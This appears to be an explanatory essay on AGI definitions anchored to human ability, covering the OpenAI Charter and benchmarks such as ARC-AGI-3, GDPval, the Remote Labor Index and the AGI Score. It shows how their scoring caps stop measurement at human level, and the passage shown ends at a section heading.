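# AGI definitions anchored to human abilities: why they stop at human level and what could measure more

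## What it means to define AGI by human ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly any kind of intellectual work, rather than one that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. People haven't agreed on how capable such a system must be, but most definitions compare it with humans. These definitions are human-anchored, and a system reaches human parity when it does as well as the comparison group on the chosen tasks.

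Definitions of AGI based on human ability work reasonably well while machines are worse than people at most things. Once machines are better, these definitions put systems of very different ability in the same category.

### From an arms-race paper to a company goal

The earliest known use of the term is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* is about the arms races that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off. Gubrud defined artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can take over in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His definition refers to people because they are what the machines would replace. He concluded that reproducing human intelligence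 would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine with human reasoning would also work without tiring, have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and be manufactured ready to work, without twenty years of schooling.

The people who later spread the term did not know his paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001. Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, psychologists' name for the general ability behind IQ scores, but was less happy with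 "general", since no real system is good at everything.

The book's own definition does not mention human ability. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, AGI meant systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. This definition sets no upper limit on ability and no clear minimum, because nobody can say how much variety is enough. The lack of a clear minimum may be why a different wording caught on.

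The wording that caught on described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, credit Legg and Goertzel with popularising it among computer scientists, and list it among nine prominent formulations of AGI or something close to it. Most later definitions still compare machines with humans, but they differ in which abilities or which humans they use. In 2015, the robotics researcher Murray Shanahan asked for a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. OpenAI's 2018 Charter used paid work as the test, and Morris and colleagues used percentiles of skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores systems across ten mental domains. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the bar at the median human's performance on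 most cognitive tasks, and treats that level as one region on a continuous scale of intelligence.

Public usage is looser than any of these definitions. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) remarks that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but still lack essential faculties by others.

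### Why people became the standard

One reason to define AGI by human ability is that humans are, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, "the only existing example of general intelligence". Researchers who want to test for generality can also draw on more than a century of work on how to test human mental abilities.

The other reason is practical, and it already appears in Gubrud's paper. Human parity is roughly the point at which an employer or an army could use a machine where it now needs a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a definition of this kind in its briefing *AGI*: AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. The briefing then discusses wages, unemployment, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Legislators and regulators can attach rules to such a threshold more easily than to a point on an abstract scale.

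Some researchers reject the standard outright. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is a bundle of specialised abilities shaped by particular evolutionary pressures, so human performance is not the natural reference point for progress. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to important tasks, whether or not humans can do them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human-level" is a sociological comparison unfit for a theoretical definition, because people are good at the narrow range of tasks that their environment and culture require. Goertzel similarly told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

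These objections are strong against the first reason but weak against the second, practical one. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can do an accountant's job has to compare it with accountants, even if accountants are a narrow sample of possible minds. This makes human parity a useful milestone, but it doesn't justify ending the scale there.

### The five components

Every human-anchored definition depends on five choices, whether or not its authors spell them out:

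1. a reference group, meaning the humans who serve as the comparison;
2. a list of tasks;
3. a rule for comparing the system's result with the human result on one task;
4. a way of combining the tasks;
5. a threshold that the combined result must reach.

One-sentence definitions usually fix one or two of these and leave the rest to the reader. Morris and colleagues asked which tasks and which people the Legg and Goertzel wording meant, but their own proposal leaves open the task list and the required share of tasks. These gaps matter most when somebody claims success. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that performance-based definitions leave "human" unspecified, so a claimant can succeed by quietly choosing a favourable comparison group, and can enlarge or shrink the task set afterwards. *The Relativity of AGI* adds that the definitions also set no fixed budget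 of resources. This matters because a person with a library and a week can do more than the same person with a pencil and an hour.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark that fills in all five. The benchmark is a set of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal.

The reference group is ten members of the public for each game. The tasks are 135 games, each finished by at least two of its ten testers the first time they saw it. The comparison rule uses action counts. For each level, the scorers divide the median successful human's count by the AI's, cap the ratio at 1.15, and square it. If the human needs 10 actions and the AI 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the credit is 1%. To combine the results, the scorers give later levels more weight, cap each game's score at 100% (lower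 if the AI leaves levels unfinished), and average over all games. The threshold for beating the benchmark is matching human efficiency on average across the private games. This is not a threshold for AGI itself, since AGI Society notes that ARC Prize warns against treating a top score as proof of AGI.

Any of these choices could be made differently. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced two changes to the scoring. The baseline on each level moved from the second-best human to the median player, because one lucky run could set the old standard. The ceiling on each level rose above 100%, so that a player who did badly on one level could make up for it on others. The median player is easier to match, so a system's score could rise with no change in the system.

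### Where the cap enters

A cap by construction is a maximum score set by how a measure works, regardless of what the system can do. Two of the five components of human-anchored definitions create such a cap. The comparison rule gives no extra credit for performance above the human mark, and the task list omits tasks that no human can do.

The cap on performance takes three forms. The simplest is a yes-or-no threshold, which records only whether the system does at least as well as the reference group. The second is a ratio cut off at 1, which gives partial credit below the human result but no extra credit above it. The third is a rank among people. For instance, Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of those adults the machine outperforms. A rank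 can measure improvement beyond the typical person, but not beyond the best person in the sample.

The ratio form is simple enough to write down:

$$S = \sum_i w_i \times \min\left(1, \frac{a_i}{h_i}\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the system's result on task $i$, $h_i$ is the human result, and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. Suppose three tasks have equal weights, and in one day the median person in the reference group solves 12 mathematics problems, translates 8 pages and fixes 5 software faults. System A does exactly the same. System B solves 120 problems, translates 80 pages and fixes 50 faults. A's ratios are all 1 and B's are all 10, but the formula caps each ratio at 1, so both systems score 100%.

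Two more systems illustrate the cap's benefits and drawbacks. System C matches B at mathematics and translation but cannot fix any faults. System D is a hundred times better than people at everything. For the rank column, we assume that everyone in the reference group fixes at least one fault and that no one exceeds five times the median on any task.

| System | Ratio to human result on the three tasks | Human level on all three? | Capped score S | Average share of people outperformed | Average with no cap |
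|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | yes | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| B | 10, 10, 10 | yes | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| C | 10, 10, 0 | no | 67% | 67% | 6.7 |
| D | 100, 100, 100 | yes | 100% | 100% | 100 |

The rank separates A from B, which the other two capped forms do not, but only the last column separates B from D. However, that column also puts C, which is useless at a third of the work, well above A, which can do all of it. People who design such measures want breadth, and a cap stops a system from making up for a missing ability with a surplus elsewhere. The ARC Prize Foundation gives a similar reason for its limit of 1.15. If a human needs 20 actions for a level and an AI finds a loophole that takes 2, the ratio of 10 would dominate the average for the whole game.

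The cap is deliberate and has a decent reason behind it, but it is not the only way to get this effect. The geometric mean of the three ratios (the cube root of their product) is 1 for A, 10 for B, 0 for C and 100 for D. It penalizes the lopsided system and still separates B from D, but a single zero brings a system's score to zero, however high its other ratios are.

Changing the comparison rule does nothing about the task list. If no human can do a task at all, $h_i$ is zero and the ratio $a_i/h_i$ has no value. The yes-or-no form fares no better, because a system that also achieves nothing has done "at least as well" as people and passes. With a rank, any system that makes some headway on the task outperforms everyone, and further headway counts for nothing. Designers mostly avoid the problem by leaving such tasks out. The ARC Prize Foundation sends a game back to its developer if fewer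 than two of the ten testers can finish it, which is sensible for a test of human-like learning and also guarantees that the list contains nothing beyond human reach. (The top tier in Morris and colleagues' scale is a partial exception, since it allows for skills that no human has.)

Burnell and colleagues themselves think artificial systems will probably have cognitive processes that humans lack. A profile of ten human faculties would not measure those processes. A list of typical adult tasks would also leave out the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI put forward a solution in September 2026. According to the company's account, as relayed by AGI Society, an internal model generated the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it.

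Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have already come close to the maximum. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. By early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes this as effectively human parity on the benchmark. That description is fair, but human parity is also the most that a score on this benchmark can show. R&D World reports that Astra with the adapter averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, a difference the headline score leaves out. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that systems score so near the top that their scores no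 longer distinguish them. A successor that needed only a tenth of the human moves could improve on Astra's 99.9% by at most 0.1 of a percentage point.

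## Definitions based on economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives the best-known human-anchored definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For several years, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to its partner Microsoft were due to stop once OpenAI reached AGI. Every term in the Charter's definition is open to interpretation.

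### The terms of the Charter

An autonomous system works without a person directing each step. This condition excludes even very useful tools. An assistant that made every lawyer ten times as productive would not count if a lawyer still had to check its work. OpenAI does not say how much supervision is too much. The plural "systems" also allows a reading, probably unintended, in which a thousand specialised machines together meet the definition even though none of them is general.

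Like most such definitions, the Charter doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. It also doesn't specify what to compare, such as quality or cost. If a translation system makes slightly more mistakes than a professional but charges a thousandth of the price, its work is worse but cheaper, and clients may well stop hiring the professional.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but the share depends on whether we count workers or wages. In a company with 60 clerks who earn $30,000 a year and 40 engineers who earn $90,000, an AI that outperforms only the clerks covers 60% of the workers but a third of the wage bill.

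"Economically valuable" work is, roughly, work that somebody pays for. That leaves out housework and raising one's own children. It includes bricklaying and surgery, so a system with no body might fall short whatever its intellect. (METR's definition avoids this problem by counting only non-physical work.)

However one settles these questions, the result is a share:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i v_i \, b_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

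Here $v_i$ is the value of job $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the system outperforms humans at that job and 0 if it doesn't. $C$ cannot exceed 100%, and a system meets the Charter's definition at any $C$ above 50%, so the definition doesn't distinguish a system at 51% from one at 100%. Because $b_i$ can only be 0 or 1, $C$ also doesn't measure how far a system exceeds people at any job.

### The changing basket of work

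To calculate the share of economically valuable work that an AI can do, we need a list of jobs and their values from a particular date. Statisticians face the same choice of date when they pick the basket of goods they use to measure inflation. For AGI, both of the obvious choices of date cause problems.

Suppose first that the list stays fixed and comes from a farming country before mechanisation, where 60 of every 100 workers farm and all 100 earn about the same. (The numbers are invented for simplicity.) Tractors and combine harvesters later allow 2 people to grow the same crops. The machines now do the work of 58 of the original 100 workers, which is most of the economically valuable work on the list, but nobody would call them AGI. The word "autonomous" excludes them only while they need a human driver.

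Now suppose the statisticians update the list every year. Customers in a small economy spend $50 million a year on bookkeeping and $50 million on nursing. An AI takes over all the bookkeeping and does it for $1 million. At the old prices, it does 50% of the work by value. At the new prices, its share drops to about 2%, because it made bookkeeping so cheap that customers now spend only $1 million of their $51 million on it. People would buy more bookkeeping at the lower price, but they would have to buy fifty times as much to bring the share back to 50%.

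Workers also move to jobs that machines can't yet do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who once did calculations for a living. When the electronic calculator took over their job, they retrained, and the calculator could do none of their new tasks. Mazeika and colleagues think AI is different, because a system that could do all current remote work, without special tuning to the test, would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as they appeared. If they are right, changes in the available work are a problem mainly when measuring systems that can't yet do all of it. A system that can do half of today's work might stay near half, or well below it, for years even as it keeps improving.

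The basket of economically valuable work already seems to be changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew. Clients were asking for new combinations of skills, and AI-related projects had larger budgets.

One remedy is to weight tasks by their economic value at a fixed, stated date. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. With fixed weights, a task counts just as much after AI makes it cheap. The scale is also more informative than a single threshold at "most", since it distinguishes 60% from 95%. But it still ends at 100%,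 so Davidson has to describe further progress in other terms, such as the amount of computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

Besides their AGI score across ten mental domains, Hendrycks and colleagues define "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people and so makes human labour economically obsolete. This standard is stricter than the Charter's, because it replaces "most" with "almost all" and adds cost to the comparison, but it is still pass-or-fail.

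### GDPval

OpenAI researchers have built a test that comes close to the Charter's wording. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote for a prospective client.

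Another expert from the same occupation sees the request and ranks two or more pieces of finished work without being told which came from a person. Each comparison takes over an hour. The main score is the system's win rate against the human professional, often with ties added. The blinding is imperfect because experts could sometimes guess the source from the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

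When OpenAI published the test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Wins alone were more than half, so on a literal reading an AI system was already outperforming experts at most of the tasks on a list of economically valuable work.

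GDPval provides considerable evidence about whether models "outperform" humans, but very little about whether they are "highly autonomous". Each task gives all the necessary background in a single prompt, and nobody asks for changes afterwards. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual labour, work that depends on proprietary software, and work that involves communication between people. They also found that models did worse when the prompt gave less context.

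### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses tasks that are closer to whole jobs. Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had completed for paying clients. The work includes product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Projects took their human authors a mean of 28.9 hours and cost a mean of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. In one project, a client wants an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, and expects a 3D model and photorealistic images in two colours of gold.

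The AI receives the client's brief and files and delivers finished work. Three evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that a majority of the evaluators judge acceptable. Of the first six systems tested, in 2025, the agent Manus scored highest, at 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

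Scores rose quickly after that. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, with better software around the model and up to 24 hours per project. In November, Anthropic published comparisons in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

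GDPval put the best AI above the halfway mark in February, while the Remote Labor Index still put it below in November. The results differ mostly because the tests cover different work. GDPval leans towards research and writing, which suit language models, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards visual and multimedia projects, which suit them much less. Neither is a fair sample of the whole economy. A company could therefore cite a respectable benchmark to support either announcing or denying AGI under the Charter.

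### Once the AI wins every comparison

Patwardhan and colleagues list "no upper limit" among the advantages of GDPval, meaning that testers could replace the human baseline with increasingly strong AI models and keep comparing. But the win rate against humans has an upper limit, as do most of the figures these two tests produce.

| Measure | Value once AI beats the human on every task | What could still change |
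|---|---|---|
| GDPval win rate | 100% | nothing, unless testers change the baseline |
| Automation rate | 100% | nothing |
| Dollars earned | $143,991 | nothing |
| Elo rating | no finite value from human comparisons | differences between AI systems |
| Autoflation | depends on the AI's price | the price, with a limit at 100% |

The last two rows involve Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn wins and losses into points. On the Remote Labor Index, a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and Mazeika and colleagues fix the human baseline at 1,000. Manus scored 509 in the first round. If an AI beats people every time, the odds have no finite value, and only comparisons with other AIs can place it on the scale. Suppose a new system beats one rated 1,400 ten times for every loss. The new system gets 1,800, and its successor could get 2,200, with no human taking part.

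The formula has no cap, but the tasks and the judges may limit how high scores can go. Brand and Burnham point out that some GDPval tasks leave little room to improve on the human's answer. For example, once a reply to a question about a savings plan is correct, clear and polite, there isn't much to add. If two systems both write such a reply, judges can only choose between them by taste. Judges already find it harder to choose between two AI deliverables than to say whether a client would accept one. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on acceptance and 56.9% of the time on which of two AI versions was better, where chance agreement would be 33%.

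AI judges do not yet solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tested it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so such a judge can track relative progress even when its pass rates are very inaccurate.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is an independent version of GDPval without a human baseline. It sets one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 points and rates the others by blind comparisons. In late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856, all within the margin of error. Fable 5.2 came sixth with 1,830, although it had nearly double Opus 5.5's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. The two models may be about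 equal at office work, or the tasks may be too easy to show what the stronger one can do. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, and they no longer measure how the models compare with people.

Autoflation measures price instead of quality. It is the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls when a buyer always takes the cheapest acceptable option:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \min(H_k, A_k)}{\sum_k H_k}$$

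$H_k$ is what the human charged for project $k$, and $A_k$ is the lowest price at which any AI completes it successfully (infinite if none does). An AI that completed the average project, priced at $633, for $50 would cut the cost by 92%. At $5 the cut would be 99%, and at 50 cents it would be 99.9%. Each tenfold drop in price adds less to the measure, which cannot exceed 100%. Dividing the human price by the AI price would instead give about 13, 127 and 1,270. The same data could therefore support a scale with no upper limit, although cheaper computer chips would raise a system's score just as better reasoning would.

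### Is economic value a measure of intelligence?

Morris and colleagues like that the Charter's definition concerns what a system can do instead of how it works inside, and that economic value suggests a way to measure this. But they object that many abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding, have no clear price. Some of their value turns up indirectly, in film sales or a manager's salary, but it is doubtful that all of it does. They also object that economic value seems to require deployment. A system might be able to do a job but never do it, because the law forbids it or customers prefer a person.

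The second objection is weaker against tests like GDPval than against the Charter's bare wording. Patwardhan and colleagues chose to test capability directly because usage and growth statistics reflect what a technology can do only once it has spread through the economy, which took years or decades for electricity and computers. Their experts compare finished pieces of work, so no employer has to buy anything. The first objection still applies, because nobody pays for most of what people do with their minds, and the price of the rest depends on both how hard it is and how many others can do it.

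The definition is useful for economic planning even if it is a poor theory of intelligence. Most adults live on their own earnings from work or those of someone in their household. If a machine can do that work better and for less money, their income is at risk whether or not the machine is creative or understands anything. A government planning for unemployment, or for a tax system that relies on wages, needs to know what share of paid work AI can do, which a test of reasoning puzzles doesn't measure. The cap at 100% is also less of a defect for this purpose. Once machines can do all paid work better and for less money, further improvement could still matter a great deal for science or military power, but it wouldn't increase the number of jobs they can take over.

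### The profit test and the "AGI era"

Tech Trenches, a newsletter, relays a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. This threshold involves no comparison with humans, and profit as a scale does not stop at human level, since a system could earn $200 billion or $2 trillion.

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A narrow product with a monopoly could pass the test, and a brilliant system could fail it because its makers gave it away. If five companies had equally capable systems, price competition might leave each with less profit than a single company with a weaker system and no rivals. The deployment objection also applies fully here, since profit has to come from customers.

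On April 27, 2026, OpenAI announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, interprets this as the end of the clause that had tied the payments to AGI.

A day earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement that keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but doesn't define AGI. The five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online interprets the statement as a shift away from the Charter's emphasis on long-term safety and future AGI, and towards the power and economic effects that AI already has. The Charter remains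 on OpenAI's website with its definition of AGI unchanged.

At a briefing for reporters when GPT-6 Astra launched on September 3, Brockman said of the arrival of AGI that "it might be about this model", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In another account of the briefing, which Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler himself thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

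OpenAI could use GDPval to test the claim against its Charter, but Tech Trenches notes that the launch materials included many benchmark results and none from GDPval. It fairly adds that a high score would not have proved AGI and that the omission doesn't disprove it. On the Remote Labor Index, another test of paid work, Astra scored 20.8%, far short of the Charter's "most". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including Astra's successor, on tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

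## Percentage scores on tests of human cognitive abilities

It can be hard to tell why a system fails a test of paid work. A model that delivers a corrupted animation may lack visual skill, memory or merely the right software. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues test ten kinds of mental ability separately instead of measuring economic value, using tasks modelled on psychologists' tests for people. The results add up to an "AGI Score" between 0% and 100%, where 100% means the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

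### Where the ten domains come from

The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow it. The theory grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few abilities that explain many test results.

Suppose researchers give 20 tests to 1,000 people. The simplest model assumes that one ability affects all the scores:

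$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on test $j$ (on a standard scale), $f_i$ is that person's level of the ability, and $\lambda_j$, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on the ability. The last term covers everything else, including luck. If these leftovers are unrelated to one another and to the ability, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56. Researchers see only the correlations, so they estimate the loadings that fit them best.

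A single ability rarely explains all the correlations between test scores. Vocabulary and reading scores correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores for mentally rotating shapes, so researchers add more factors. The resulting theory has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spotting the rule behind a pattern. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top level is the general factor, g, which is included because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others.

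Hendrycks and colleagues use the two lower levels as a checklist. Their total, the "AGI Score", is a sum of points and doesn't estimate g, although the name might suggest that it does.

### How the points add up

Each domain is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage gives 4 points for linking unrelated items, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. In one task, the AI reads a 3,000-word story, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then answers questions about the plot. It answers in a new session with search tools switched off, so it can't look back at the text.

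| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, pattern puzzles, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing recent information | 2 | 4 |
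| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples and name existing benchmarks where they can, but they don't provide a dataset to run, and they leave the marking to whoever does the testing. They usually treat a benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend rephrasing the questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. A company therefore can't pass simply by training on a fixed answer key. However, two graders can reach different totals for the same model, a disadvantage Hendrycks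 and colleagues accept.

The human standard also varies between tests. For speed, it is the average well-educated adult. For most of general knowledge, it is the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. That grade often puts a candidate in about the top fifth. On both the verbal and visual versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test made up of pattern puzzles, a system earns no points below the 50th percentile of the human population, 1 point from the 50th, and 2 points from the 90th. Many well-educated adults would lose points on these tests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which takes much more than a degree.

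Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the framework still gave only the two totals above. Some of the newer models' gains are easy to guess. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. GPT-6 Astra would probably earn the 1 point for this ability, because with an adapter it nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a related challenge.

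In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI is already about halfway to AGI and that most of the remaining work is ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, a member of the team, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When he later recommended the essay to readers, he added that the latest models had made him more confident.

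However, "halfway" is a loose description because the points aren't equally difficult to gain. One point might require a faster way to process images, and another might require a new kind of memory.

### Full marks in mathematics

GPT-5 already has all 10 points in mathematics. Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are each worth 2 points, one for basic ability and one for proficiency. Proficiency in algebra and geometry means solving problems at the level of MathCounts, an American school competition, while proficiency in calculus goes no further than an early university course.

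One of the harder probability questions concerns an airline that has accepted 12 bookings for a plane with 10 seats. Seven passengers will certainly come, and each of the other five has a 50% chance of coming. The plane will have too few seats if at least four of those five come, which has a probability of 6/32, or about 19%.

A model that can reliably answer such questions cannot score any higher in this domain. The OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 would get the same 10 points as GPT-5, and if it were no better at anything else, its total would still be 57%. The cap applies to each domain separately, so it limits scores long before the total approaches 100%.

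Scores on the smaller items are capped too. In science, the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology earns the full 2 points. A third subject adds nothing because Hendrycks and colleagues are testing for "appreciable knowledge of science". In speech recognition, a model needs an error rate below 5.83% on clear recordings, and it gets no extra credit for reaching 1%.

Reading speed is worth 1 point. One suggested check is how long a model takes to start answering a prompt of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or around 75,000 words. An adult who reads 250 words a minute would need five hours to read that much. GPT-4 already had this point in 2023, and later models cannot score higher by reading faster.

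### Replacing the average

Adding up ten domains lets strength in one hide weakness in another. GPT-5 gets 57% although it cannot retain anything new from one session to the next. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory is not half of a general intelligence, and proposes a family of averages that penalises such gaps:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

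Each $s_i$ is a domain score between 0 and 100, and $p$ sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. At $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. For a system with scores of 100 and 25 in two domains, the three averages are 62.5, 50 and 40.

Instead of choosing one value of $p$, Fourati takes the average of $M_p$ over the whole range from −1 to 1:

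| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati works from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

The zero for memory storage causes most of the drop from 58% to 24%. Because the harmonic mean requires dividing by each score, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number is used. If GPT-5 scored 1 out of 100 on memory storage, its ordinary average would rise by only 0.1 points, but its average over the range would jump from 24% to about 36%. This measure is too sensitive at the bottom, since it moves by 12 points when the difference between remembering nothing and remembering 1% of what an adult does is too small to notice.

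Fourati's evidence for the lower figure is that it resembles results on hard reasoning benchmarks. The strongest version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, and that score is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the percentage on a puzzle benchmark depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. A slightly easier set could have produced a score that matched the ordinary average instead.

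The change doesn't remove the cap, though Fourati is right that an uneven profile needs a penalty. Every average in this family lies between the lowest and the highest domain score, so if no domain can exceed 100%, neither can $M_p$ for any $p$, nor can the average over the range. A model with full marks in all ten domains gets 100% under each version, and a more capable model would get the same score.

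Removing the cap would require changing the domain scores themselves. Suppose GPT-5's mathematics score rose to 1,000, ten times the human mark. The ordinary average would rise from 58 to 148, which would be absurd for a system with no long-term memory. The geometric mean would rise only from 16 to 20. The harder problem is deciding what 1,000% of an adult's mathematical ability means. It could mean solving school problems ten times as fast, or solving problems ten times as hard in some sense that nobody has defined.

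### The case for stopping at human level

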